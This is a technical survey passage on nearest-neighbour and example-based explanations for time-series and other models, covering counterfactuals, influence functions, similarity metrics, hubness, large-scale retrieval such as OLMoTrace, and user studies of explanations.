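Researchers who look for neighbours among embedded heart traces mostly do so to test the encoder. *Echo2ECG* (2026) trains an encoder for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and evaluates it with a vote among the five nearest training recordings. The tasks include judging how well the heart pumps and detecting structural heart disease. *Learning General Representation of 12-Lead Electrocardiogram with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2024) assigns each recording to the class with the closest average embedding. Of the paper's two encoders, the one that did better with a trained linear classifier did worse on this test. An encoder that separates diseases well for a trained classifier can therefore be the worse choice for measuring distances.

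Both papers compare the neighbours with correct diagnoses, not with the predictions of a network that needs explaining. The closest available figures come from Fang and colleagues' tests on the UCR archive, where a neighbour vote on Mantis embeddings was two percentage points less accurate than the best trained classifier. This gap reveals very little about how often the two agreed, because they could have disagreed on between 2% and 43.8% of the series, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped.

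A few earlier systems were meant to explain predictions. *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020) mentions a proposal to pass a network's features for haemodialysis data to a system that reasons from past cases. It also mentions a 2019 network by Gee and colleagues that learned prototypes, which are examples that best represent a class. Prototypes show what a network treats as typical, but they describe the class rather than individual predictions. Delaney and colleagues add that prototypes don't show which part of a series matters.

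*Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) suggests a check that needs no labels. Shifting an ECG in time, with the end wrapping round to the start, leaves the heartbeat the same. If the classifier's prediction also stays the same, a faithful map of the important moments should shift with the ECG. By the same logic, a faithful list of neighbours should not change. Neighbours found from hidden states averaged over time should come close to passing this check, but neighbours found by Euclidean distance on the raw values could change completely.

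### Native Guide: borrowing from the nearest unlike neighbour

Ordinary neighbours show what an input resembles, but not what would have to be different for the model to change its answer. A counterfactual explanation shows this by presenting an altered input that the model puts in another class. Native Guide, the method that Delaney and colleagues propose, builds one from a training example:

1. Find the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest training series that belongs to a different class.
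2. Work out how much each time step contributes to the network's score. In a network with global average pooling, this is the term for that step in the sum that gives the score.
3. Choose a short stretch where the contributions are largest, and copy the neighbour's values for that stretch into the input.
4. Run the network on the result. If the class has not changed, lengthen the stretch and try again.

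In the worst case the stretch grows to the full length, and the explanation is simply the neighbour.

Suppose the input is a normal heartbeat, (0, 1, 5, 1, 0, 0), and its nearest unlike neighbour is an abnormal one, (0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1). Copying only the neighbour's third value into the input gives (0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0). If the network predicts "abnormal" for this series, the lower peak was enough to change the prediction without the raised ending.

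Delaney and colleagues measure proximity, or how little the input had to change, as

$$\frac{d(\text{input},\ \text{counterfactual})}{d(\text{input},\ \text{nearest unlike neighbour})}$$

With the sum of absolute differences as the distance *d*, the heartbeat example gives 3/5, or 0.6. The tests used a convolutional network and five small UCR datasets, with 20 to 100 training series each. Native Guide's counterfactuals were significantly closer to the input than the unlike neighbours were. But the counterfactual matches the input outside the copied stretch and the neighbour inside it, so it can never be farther from the input than the neighbour is, and only the size of the reduction is informative.

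The comparison with Wachter and colleagues' standard method is more useful. That method can adjust any time step and searches for a small total change that flips the class. Its counterfactuals were also close to the input, but they often had erratic spikes. Delaney and colleagues measured plausibility with outlier detectors, which flag series unlike the rest of the data. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that two of the detectors flagged.

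| Dataset | Local outlier factor: Wachter | Local outlier factor: Native Guide | One-class SVM: Wachter | One-class SVM: Native Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF (simulated) | 9% | 0% | 69% | 50% |
| Chinatown (traffic) | 11% | 0% | 44% | 7% |
| Coffee (spectra) | 4% | 4% | 25% | 14% |
| ECG200 (heartbeats) | 22% | 2% | 50% | 16% |
| GunPoint (movement) | 19% | 23% | 18% | 11% |

Across all four detectors, Native Guide did better in 18 of 20 comparisons, but the absolute numbers are hard to trust because one detector flagged none of the CBF counterfactuals and another flagged half of them. A counterfactual can also look odd even when both its sources are real, because the copied stretch may not join smoothly with the rest. Delaney and colleagues call outlier detection an imperfect substitute for asking experts.

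In one Coffee example, the copied stretch covered the part of the spectrum that reflects caffeine content, and Arabica beans contain less caffeine than Robusta. This suggests that the network had learned a real difference between the beans.

Native Guide is more of an explanation of the model than a plain list of neighbours, because it tests how the model responds to a changed input. However, in these experiments the neighbour was chosen by Euclidean distance on the raw series, so the network determined only the predicted class and which stretch was copied. The method also doesn't show whether the neighbour influenced training.

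*What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) reviews six families of time-series counterfactuals. Schlegel and Seidl rate methods built on real examples, such as Native Guide, high for realism and for keeping the series coherent over time. They rate them medium to high for reliably changing the class and for limiting how much of the series changes. These ratings are judgements drawn from the literature, not benchmark scores. They report that unconstrained optimisation can alter more than 70% of the time steps, each by a tiny amount, which makes the result hard to read.

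The main weakness of these methods is that they depend on the training data. If the other class has no suitable neighbour, the counterfactual will be poor. Schlegel and Seidl add that the search favours common patterns and may miss rare but valid alternatives. Delaney and colleagues demonstrate a partial remedy, which is to repeat the procedure with the second-nearest unlike neighbour and show both results.

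### EXCODER: matching codes instead of distances

Another way to find similar training series is to turn each series into a sequence of symbols and look for exact matches. *EXCODER* (Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues, 2026) replaces each stretch of 25 time steps with a code from a fixed set. Two of its three versions learn the codes by training a network to reconstruct the series from them. The classifier receives only the codes, so two series with the same code at some position give it identical input there. This ties the match to the model much more closely than a high cosine similarity does.

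Their measure, Similar Subsequence Accuracy (SSA), checks whether the codes that matter for a prediction are typical of the class. First, a feature-scoring method such as LIME finds the most important position in a test series. The next step is to find every training series that has the same short code sequence at the same position, and count how many of them share the test series' class. For *C* classes,

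$$\mathrm{SSA}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\text{matches of class-}c\text{ test series that also belong to class }c}{\text{all matches of class-}c\text{ test series}}$$

Suppose one faulty weld has 40 matches, 36 of them faulty, and another has 10 matches, 2 of them faulty. The score for the class of faulty welds is 38/50, or 0.76. If the codes were unrelated to the class, SSA would be about 1/*C* for *C* classes, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.2 for five.

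Hahn and colleagues used 126,000 training series from arc welding, 13,000 from machine-tool vibrations and 87,000 single heartbeats in five classes. On all three datasets, LIME had the largest advantage over randomly chosen positions. The researchers used sequences of at most three codes, or 75 time steps, because longer ones had too few matches.

A high SSA shows that the highlighted pattern is typical of its class in the data, but not that the classifier relied on it, because the published algorithm counts correct labels rather than the classifier's predictions. A separate experiment tested reliance by hiding the parts of each series with the highest importance scores first and measuring how much more this reduced the classifier's performance than hiding random parts. The table gives the best result for classifiers that use codes and for those that use raw values. Zero means the importance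 scores were no better than chance.

| Data | Best result with codes | Best result with raw values |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Welding | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Machine tools | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Codes make matching easy, but on the two larger datasets the best importance scores came from raw values. The machine-tool result means little because two of the raw-value models averaged an F1 of 0.49, the same as a model that always predicts the common class and so has no decisions to explain. About 96% of the machine-tool series belong to that class.

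### When the neighbours' continuations make the forecast

A forecaster predicts numbers, so its training windows have no class labels to vote with. But each window has a continuation, the values that came next, and the neighbours' continuations can be averaged in place of a vote. If the search compares only the shapes of the windows, the continuations have to be rescaled to the level and spread of the input:

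$$\hat y=\mu+s\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\frac{y_i-\mu_i}{s_i}$$

Here μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the input window, μ<sub>i</sub> and *s<sub>i</sub>* are those of neighbour *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the value that followed the neighbour, and the weights *w<sub>i</sub>* add up to 1. If the input is (10, 12, 14) and its only neighbour is (100, 120, 140), followed by 160, the forecast is 16.

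This works only if similar pasts lead to similar futures. Electricity use often meets this condition because it follows daily and weekly patterns. A random walk fails it because each change is independent of all earlier ones. If the changes have mean 0 and variance σ², repeating the last value gives an expected squared error of σ². Adding the average next change of *k* neighbours raises this to σ²(1 + 1/*k*), so using one neighbour doubles the expected squared error, however closely its past matches. An average can also hide disagreement. If half the neighbours rose sharply and half fell sharply, the forecast is flat. Showing each neighbour's continuation separately would reveal the disagreement.

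Retrieval-augmented forecasters such as TimeRAF give the retrieved series to a network as extra input. TimeRAF's trained retriever was only slightly better than a plain cosine search, so similar series were almost as useful as series chosen for their usefulness. This comparison doesn't show how much retrieval itself helps. A user can easily check whether a forecast depends on a retrieved series by removing that series from the input and running the network again, without retraining.

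If a forecasting model never receives the neighbours as input, their continuations provide a second forecast to compare with the model's own. The average gap between the two forecasts, regardless of the actual outcome, would be the equivalent of an agreement rate. Even a tiny gap would not show that the model learned its forecast from those windows.

A formula in *TimeInf* shows why. It applies to a linear forecaster, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of past ones. Suppose a training window with past *z* and next value *y* gets slightly more weight in training. The forecast for an input *x* then changes, per unit of added weight, by

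$$x^{\top}A^{-1}z\,(y-\hat y)$$

where *A* is the average of $zz^{\top}$ over the training windows and *ŷ* is the model's forecast for the training window. The first part measures similarity, after adjusting for the rest of the data. The second part is the model's error on the training window. If the model already predicts a neighbour's continuation perfectly, that neighbour has no influence, even if its past is identical to the input.

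Suppose a model forecasts 0.8 times the last value, *A* = 4, and the input is 2. A training window with the same past, 2, and a next value of 1.7 has an error of 0.1, so its influence is 2 × 2 × 0.1 / 4 = 0.1. Another window has a past of −4 and a next value of −2.2, but the model forecasts −3.2, so the error is 1. Its influence is 2 × (−4) × 1 / 4 = −2, twenty times as large in magnitude, though its past has the opposite sign to the input.

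### Retraining tests on time series

*TimeInf* includes a proper retraining test. Each run took 3,000 consecutive training values, divided them into blocks of 100 and scored each block by its average influence on a validation set. It then deleted the most helpful blocks first, retraining a linear forecaster after each deletion. There were 100 runs on each of four datasets. On road traffic, deleting 30% of the blocks lowered R², the share of variation that the forecasts explain, by more than 10%. Deleting the same number of blocks chosen by the competing methods lowered it by less than 2%.

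KNN Shapley, one of the methods compared with TimeInf, comes from work on valuing training data for nearest-neighbour predictors, so it is the closest thing in the experiment to a neighbour baseline. But *TimeInf* mentions no learned embedding, and the experiment tests how much a block contributes to forecasts in general, not explanations of single forecasts. In one example from electricity data, the most influential blocks for a single test block captured its periodic pattern, which is weak evidence that similar windows can also be influential.

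*Lightweight Time Series Data Valuation on Time Series Foundation Models* applies the idea to large pretrained forecasters. Its method, LTSV, trains the model for one step on a block and records how much the error on other data falls. The paper tests LTSV by training three smaller forecasters on the 20% of each of five datasets that it ranks best. These forecasters had a lower squared error than ones trained on randomly chosen data in all 15 combinations of forecaster and dataset, and a lower error than ones trained on the influence function's choices in 7. The baselines again include no neighbours from an embedding.

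For recordings with several channels, Wang, Xie and Chen (2024), in *Channel-wise Influence*, split the gradient dot product into one term for each pair of channels:

$$g(z)\cdot g(z')=\sum_i\sum_j g(c_i)\cdot g(c'_j)$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* and *c′<sub>j</sub>* are channels of the test and training recordings. The terms estimate, for example, whether training on a pressure signal helps the model predict temperature. Similarity between whole recordings cannot answer that question.

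Gradient scores have a practical drawback for pretrained encoders. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, point out that a gradient score needs a loss, and an encoder trained to reconstruct its input gets that loss through a decoder that users later discard. The score then partly reflects a component the deployed system doesn't use, whereas a neighbour search needs only the embedding.

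No published retraining test appears to compare embedding neighbours with gradient-based scores on time series. It is therefore unknown whether deleting a forecast's nearest training windows would change it more than deleting random ones, or how close a quick neighbour search could come to the effect of a gradient-based method. On images and text, the answers depended heavily on the encoder and on how many examples were deleted, so they can't be assumed to hold for time series.

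For each of 500 test examples, *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) deleted the nearest neighbours, measured in the network's last layer, from the training set and retrained the network from scratch. It recorded how the loss changed and whether the predicted label flipped. Deleting the examples chosen by influence functions had similar effects, although the paper computed influence on only part of the training set.

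Overlapping windows would make the test harder to run on a long series. If a new 100-step window starts at every time step, each window overlaps with up to 199 windows, including itself. Deleting only the nearest window would leave almost identical copies in the training set. Deleting every window that overlaps with any of ten separate neighbours could remove 1,990 windows, so the experiment would also need a baseline that deletes equally large stretches at random.

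## What has to change in the search for neighbours?

Two people who use the same embedding can still get entirely different neighbours, depending on how they measure distance, which training examples they search and what they do about duplicates. These choices were simple in EBE-DNN because it searched small collections of mostly unrelated images. Text corpora contain many duplicates and can be too large to search exhaustively, and time-series windows cut from the same recording often overlap.

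### Dot product, cosine and Euclidean distance

Suppose the input's embedding is (4, 1) and there are four training examples:

| Training example | Dot product | Cosine | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 13 | 0.997 | 1.0 |
| (1, 3) | 7 | 0.537 | 3.6 |
| (8, 2) | 34 | 1.000 | 4.1 |
| (12, 12) | 60 | 0.857 | 13.6 |

The dot product puts (12, 12) first. It would do the same for the input (1, 4), or for any other input with positive entries, because the vector is so long that its direction hardly matters. Cosine prefers (8, 2), which is the input doubled. Euclidean distance prefers (3, 1), but it also ranks (1, 3) ahead of (8, 2), even though (1, 3) points in a very different direction. The three measures are linked by

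$$\|q-z\|^2=\|q\|^2+\|z\|^2-2\,q\cdot z$$

so if every vector has length 1, they all give the same ranking.

Cosine similarity is usually closest to what people mean by "similar", but it ignores vector length, which can carry information. In a classifier's last hidden layer, doubling the vector doubles the part of each class score that depends on the input, so a longer vector often means a more confident prediction. Euclidean distance separates a confident "cat" prediction from an uncertain one even when their vectors point in the same direction.

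### The tests by data type

Hanawa and colleagues compared these measures on classifiers for images, text and tables of measurements, but not time series. In their class test, the top-ranked training example must belong to the class the model predicted. For a harder subclass test, they randomly merged each dataset's classes into two new ones and trained a model on those. If cats and trucks both end up in class A, a test image of a cat should still retrieve a training image of a cat. The table shows the share of test examples that passed. "Cosine" and "dot" compare last hidden states, and "gradient" is the gradient cosine.

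| Data and network | Class: cosine | Class: dot | Class: gradient | Subclass: cosine | Subclass: dot | Subclass: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (images), small CNN | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 (images), small CNN | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 (images), MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| TREC (questions), LSTM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
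| AGNews (headlines), LSTM | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Vehicle (table), small network | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Segment (table), small network | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Euclidean distance scored within 0.04 of cosine in every case. The dot product failed on most of the image and table models but did slightly better than cosine on the class test for text. Its low subclass score on TREC suggests that it was finding long vectors in the right class rather than questions that resembled the input.

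One AGNews headline, about John Kerry's lead in a California poll, shows how far apart the results can be. The last hidden states matched it by cosine with a story about a hurricane approaching Florida. The gradient cosine found a headline about another poll, with George W. Bush ahead of Kerry. (So did a plain cosine between the raw inputs, without any help from the model.)

A further test checks that rankings change when an untrained network replaces the trained one. A measure that joins the hidden states of all layers into one vector was better than the gradient cosine at finding subclasses on all three image networks. But on MNIST, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with those from an untrained network, so they depended little on what the network had learned. The gradient cosine was the only measure that did well on all the tests, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it.

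That recommendation needs a qualification, because the gradient cosine takes the predicted label as an input and its label term favours training examples with the same label. A neighbour search limited to the predicted class would score 100% on the class test by construction. A fair comparison would give both methods the label, but the study does not include one. Still, the label term alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so the rest of the gradient must contribute something there.

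*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* chose the gradient cosine largely because of these results. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) repeated the class and subclass tests on MNIST with a gradient-similarity score called SIM, which passed both about 98% of the time. (The paper describes SIM as an inner product, but its scores look much more like those of Hanawa and colleagues' gradient cosine than those of their dot product.) However, a measure that finds convincing examples can be a very poor choice for cleaning data. When the task was to find deliberately mislabelled training images, SIM scored 0.03, while random guessing would score 0.5. The influence function scored 0.99 on that task but only chance level on the class test.

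### Which training examples should the search consider?

For images, limiting the search to the predicted class improved the retraining results. It also avoids confusing users. As Poché and colleagues point out, a similar example is meant to reassure the user, but it becomes confusing if the model gives it a different prediction. Filtering by the model's prediction for each training example rules out such mismatches, while filtering by training label can still let through examples that the model misclassifies.

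Either filter makes the neighbours unanimous, so their vote is no longer evidence. It is better to run the search twice, once without the filter to measure agreement and once with it to choose which neighbours to show.

Generated text has no predicted class, but a distinctive phrase can play a similar role. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that only considers training documents containing an exact stretch of the model's answer. Since almost any document contains "one of the", the system scores each matching stretch by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data:

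$$P(\text{span})=\prod_{t\,\in\,\text{span}} p(t)$$

The stretches whose token frequencies have the lowest product are the most distinctive. Three common tokens with frequencies of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 have a product of 0.00003. Two rare ones with frequencies of 0.00001 and 0.000001 have a product of 0.00000000001, so the shorter stretch is more distinctive. For an answer of *L* tokens, the system keeps the 0.05*L* most distinctive stretches, rounded up. When the researchers replaced an earlier rule that kept the longest stretches with this one, the share of top-ranked documents that a language model judged relevant rose from 57% to 64%.

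A phrase filter suits names, quotations and facts, but it is less useful for explaining why a model complied with a harmful request, since the relevant training conversations may share no wording with the answer. The obvious alternative is to filter by type of reply. Excluding refusals would remove the similar-looking examples that caused errors for hidden-state similarity in *DATE-LM*.

A forecasting model predicts a continuation rather than a class, so the search could filter past windows by what followed them. If the model forecasts a 10% rise, the search could consider only windows that preceded a rise of, say, 5% to 15%. This would find precedents for the forecast but hide similar windows that preceded a fall, so here too an unfiltered search should come first. The idea is based on an analogy with the class filter, not on an experiment. A simpler filter would keep only windows from the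 same context, such as the same sensor or season.

If few training examples resemble the input, even the nearest may be far away, as Poché and colleagues note. Filters make this more likely. Showing the similarity score, and how it compares with typical scores for other inputs, would warn the user when the nearest example is a poor match.

### Near-copies, overlapping windows and repeated sources

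A reader learns no more from five copies of a document than from one. Near-copies are easy to detect in text by comparing short word sequences. "Your parcel will arrive on Monday" contains four three-word sequences, and three of them also occur in "Your parcel will arrive on Friday". Together the sentences contain five different sequences, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Deduplication groups texts whose overlap exceeds a chosen threshold and shows one from each group. If the overlap comes from a shared template, removing the template before comparing the texts helps.

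The explanation should still give the size of each group, because the copies together may be the reason for the prediction, as with the forty mushroom pictures. Liu and colleagues originally had their system ignore any phrase that appeared more than ten times in the training data. They dropped this rule because it made the results incomplete, since many documents have more than ten copies. The system now picks ten matches at random and merges those from the same document.

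For time series, an exclusion zone prevents the search from returning the same event several times. After choosing a match, the search skips every window that overlaps with it. The input also needs an exclusion zone if it comes from a recording in the training set.

Windows that don't overlap can still be almost identical. A day-long heart recording at 70 beats per minute contains about 100,000 beats, so one patient could easily supply all five neighbours. Grouping by source allows only the best match from each patient, machine or document. The vote then comes from five patients with similar beats instead of just five similar beats, which is much stronger evidence for a diagnosis. Evaluations should also keep all of a patient's recordings on the same side of the training-test split. Otherwise, a high score may only show that the encoder recognises patients.

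These rules need a threshold or a source label. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* avoids both by evaluating the neighbours as a set. It approximates the network with a Gaussian process, a model that gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Its version for large vector databases favours sets of examples that most reduce this uncertainty.

A small calculation shows why this discourages copies. Let the uncertainty (variance) about an input start at 1, and let each training label have noise of variance 0.1. A training example with a similarity of 0.8 to the input lowers the uncertainty to

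$$1-\frac{0.8^2}{1+0.1}\approx 0.42$$

Adding an exact copy lowers it only to 0.39. Adding a different example, with a similarity of 0.7 to the input and 0.4 to the first example, lowers it to 0.24. The different example is less similar to the input than the copy is, but it adds much more information.

### Hubs

Some training examples, called hubs, appear among the neighbours of a great many inputs, including unrelated ones. With the dot product, very long vectors become hubs, but hubs can arise even when all vectors have similar lengths.

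The cause is that in high dimensions nothing is really close to anything else. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate this with 10,000 distances between random points. In 300 dimensions, most distances were around 25 and none was below 20. For a training example *z* and a random input *x* whose *d* entries have mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared distance is

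$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-z\|^2=d+\|z\|^2$$

so examples near the centre of the data are closer to everything. In three dimensions this matters little, because most inputs have some genuinely close neighbour that beats a central one. In 300 dimensions, a typical example has $\|z\|^2=300$ and lies about 24.5 from the average input. One with $\|z\|^2=250$ lies about 23.5 away, and when all the distances are so similar, that small advantage can put it on many neighbour lists.

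One can find hubs by running a large set of inputs through the search and counting how many neighbour lists each training example appears on. Nielsen and colleagues did this for 50,000 text fragments of 20 words each, comparing last-token hidden states from the final layer. Each fragment had ten neighbours, so the average count was ten. They called a fragment a hub if it appeared on at least 100 lists.

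| Model | Hubs, Euclidean | Hubs, cosine | Highest count, Euclidean | Highest count, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 404 | 156 | 887 | 455 |
| OPT-6.7B | 181 | 180 | 700 | 707 |
| OLMo-7B | 41 | 41 | 220 | 220 |
| Mistral-7B | 292 | 201 | 2,723 | 596 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85 | 34 | 279 | 164 |

Cosine clearly reduced the number of hubs in Pythia, Mistral and Llama but made almost no difference in OPT and OLMo. Every model still had some hubs. One of Pythia's largest was a fragment of an arithmetic exercise, and hubs tended to appear on the neighbour lists of unrelated texts. An early version of Pythia, saved after 512 training steps, had no hubs, so training seems to create them. Nielsen and colleagues cite earlier work that found hubs in images and time series too.

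Skewness and the Robin Hood index both summarise how uneven the counts are. Skewness is 0 if the counts are symmetric around their average and grows when a few are very large. The Robin Hood index is the share of places on the lists that would have to go to a different training example to make all the counts equal. If four training examples have counts of 0, 1, 1 and 6, four of the eight places would have to move, so the index is 0.5.

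One of the corrections that Nielsen and colleagues list is cross-domain similarity local scaling, which penalises training examples that are close to everything. For ranking the neighbours of an input *q*, it comes down to

$$s(q,z)=2\cos(q,z)-r(z)$$

where *r(z)* is the average cosine between *z* and the *k* inputs closest to it, measured in advance on a sample. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.80 with the input and an *r* of 0.78, while an ordinary example has a cosine of 0.76 and an *r* of 0.62. The scores are 0.82 and 0.90, so the ordinary example now ranks first.

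Corrections don't always improve the results. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) applied one to embeddings of words that describe piano performances. For the ADA embedding model, the Robin Hood index fell only from 0.25 to 0.21. With the correction set to neighbourhoods of eight, precision fell for lists shorter than eight, the kind explanations use. An example can also be retrieved often because it is useful. Rajani and colleagues found that BERT lost more accuracy when they removed the most frequently retrieved examples than when they removed random ones, so the top hubs are worth reading before correcting for them.

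### Searching millions of examples

An exact search compares the input with every training example. This is quick for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. For the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues searched, each stored as a vector of 768 numbers, it takes about 280 billion multiplications per query. Approximate indexes avoid most of this work by comparing the input only with examples that are likely to be close. Chen and Shah describe two common kinds, locality-sensitive hashing and randomised trees, which repeatedly split the data so that each query searches only a small part of it.

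For cosine similarity, hashing can use random planes through the origin. Each plane gives a vector one bit, depending on which side the vector lies. Two vectors at an angle θ (in degrees) get the same bit with probability

$$1-\frac{\theta}{180}$$

With 16 planes, two vectors 20 degrees apart get the same 16-bit code 15% of the time, while two at right angles do so 0.0015% of the time. Repeating this with 20 independent sets of planes raises the chance of at least one match to 96% for the close pair and only 0.03% for the other. The search then calculates exact cosines for the examples that matched. (DTW compares series without turning them into vectors, so it needs other shortcuts.)

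Missing a neighbour may matter more in an explanation than in a search engine, because the user is told that the examples shown are the closest. Running an exact search for a few hundred inputs shows how often the index misses a neighbour.

One vector can't represent every part of a long document. Splitting a 3,000-word contract into 200-word passages that overlap by 50 words gives 20 vectors, and an unusual clause can dominate one of them. If the search uses the model's own hidden states, it is better to run as much of the document as possible through the model at once and then pool each passage separately, so that each passage's vector still reflects the text before it. Grouping the results by document stops one contract from filling the list of neighbours.

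Lexical and embedding searches miss different things, so it often helps to run both and merge the results. A simple way is to give each document 1/(60 + rank) points for each list it appears on. A document that is third on one list and fifth on the other gets 0.031 points, and a document that is first on one list but missing from the other gets 0.016. A slower method, such as the gradient cosine, can then re-rank the best thousand. But it can't recover an influential document that both searches missed, like the example about an Italian cheese that changed an answer about an Italian man. Scoring a random sample of the rejected documents with the slower method would roughly show how many such documents there are.

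### Exact matches in 4.6 trillion tokens

OLMoTrace shows how far a purely lexical search can scale. It covers the full training data of OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which amounts to 3.2 billion documents. It relies on a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the corpus, ordered by the text that starts there. For the corpus "to be or not to be", the sorted list is:

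1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

Suppose the model writes "be or maybe". In alphabetical order this belongs between the first two entries, so the longest match must be with one of them. Here it is "be or". The system repeats this lookup from every token of the answer, and each lookup takes about 40 steps in each part of the index, even with trillions of tokens. It then keeps the most distinctive matching stretches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and re-ranks them with BM25, using the user's prompt and the model's answer as the query.

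In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.5 seconds on a machine without a graphics processor, but the index needed 40 terabytes of disk space. A language model judged 63% of the top-ranked documents and 55% of the top five to be relevant. The researchers used the same model to tune the system, so these percentages may be slightly too high.

Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. A match shows that the model could have seen the phrase in training. But the search, like one with MoCo embeddings, doesn't use the model, so it can't show how the model works.

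Exact matching also works poorly when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace outperformed a competing method on seven-token snippets, which rarely contain a renamed variable. But on snippets longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points lower, because each new name cut the match into short pieces that occur in many files.

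Sensor readings almost never repeat exactly, so a time series would first have to be converted into a sequence of symbols, like the codes in EXCODER. A suffix array could then find the longest shared sequences in the same way, but noise that changed a single code would break a match, just as renaming a variable does.

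## Do people understand a prediction better when shown its neighbours?

In the broadest comparison so far, people preferred examples to other explanations for every kind of data except text. It is less clear whether examples help them. Neighbours can raise people's accuracy, but they can also make a wrong prediction look right. Few experiments separate the effect of seeing the neighbours from the effect of seeing the model's prediction.

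### Which explanations people prefer

Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, trained a convolutional network on each of four kinds of data: CIFAR-10 images, tweets with positive or negative sentiment, one-second recordings of spoken words, and heart traces in five classes. For all four, they explained a prediction by retrieving the training examples with the highest cosine similarity to the input at the last convolutional layer. The methods they compared this with all mark the parts of the input that mattered to the prediction.

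Jeyakumar and colleagues surveyed online workers to capture the views of people without expertise in machine learning. Each question showed an input, the predicted class and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. After removing careless responses, they had 4,970 choices from 455 people. The table shows how often people chose each method when it was one of the two options, so 50% means no overall preference.

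| Explanation | Images | Heart traces | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 89.6% | 84.8% | 70.9% | 43.7% |
| LIME | 47.7% | – | – | 70.4% |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 32.8% | 34.7% | 59.9% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | – | – | 25.8% |
| Saliency maps | 39.4% | 40.4% | 46.1% | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | 42.0% | 48.1% | – |

Jeyakumar and colleagues attribute the text result to neighbours that could seem unrelated to the tweet. In their example, a positive tweet about cooking with a stepfather has neighbours about jogging with a mother, shopping with a friend and a glee club party. The network had learned only to separate positive tweets from negative ones, so its hidden states may have kept little other information. LIME, by contrast, usually highlighted words that people also considered positive or negative.

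SHAP, which was available for all four kinds of data, was also a stronger competitor for text. Its share was 60% when it highlighted words, compared with about a third when it highlighted pixels or stretches of a waveform. So the neighbours' lower share for text doesn't necessarily mean that people found them worse than image neighbours.

The networks were small and the tweets short, so the result may not hold for large language models or long documents. A more basic problem is that the study measured which explanations people preferred, not how well they understood the predictions. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), which published the study, thought that asking lay people which explanation they prefer in a specialised field was an ill-posed question. The attention check for the heart traces had to include the correct label, because participants could not be expected to read the traces.

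People can dislike an explanation that accurately shows what a model relies on. If a classifier recognises aeroplanes by the sky around them, a heatmap that highlights the sky reveals the flaw, but people may dislike it because they expect the plane to matter. The neighbours would be other planes in the sky, which look reassuring but don't show that the classifier is relying on the sky.

### Catching an image classifier's mistakes

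Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, directly measured how well people judge a model's predictions. They showed 98 English speakers handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, and asked whether a network had classified them correctly. Half of the 36 predictions were wrong. Each prediction came with three training images from the predicted class. One group saw the nearest neighbours according to the network's features. The other saw images that resembled the class's median image in the regions most important for recognising that class.

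The group that saw typical images judged 70% of predictions correctly and took 12.9 seconds per image, compared with 65% and 15.7 seconds for the nearest-neighbour group. People who saw typical images were more sceptical of wrong predictions but just as confident in correct ones. Yet the two groups rated their explanations as equally helpful, so a study that measured only preferences would not have detected the difference.

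The typical images were farther from the input than the nearest neighbours were. The published formula compares training images only with the class median, so, taken literally, it selects the same three images for every input with a given predicted class. The typical images probably worked better because they make it easier to see that a misclassified digit doesn't match the predicted class, whereas the digit's nearest neighbours in that class are the images that make the mistake look most plausible. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether the nearest neighbours were better than no explanation.

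In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), people worked with a classifier to identify dog breeds in images. Teams that used confidence scores, with or without heatmaps, were less accurate than the classifier alone. Teams that used three nearest neighbours did better than those using any other method.

Neighbours can also lead people to abandon a correct answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people relied on AI advice more appropriately with examples than with feature scores. But people shown examples were worse at relying on their own judgement when they should have than people who saw the advice without an explanation. The paper warns that good examples can mislead people.

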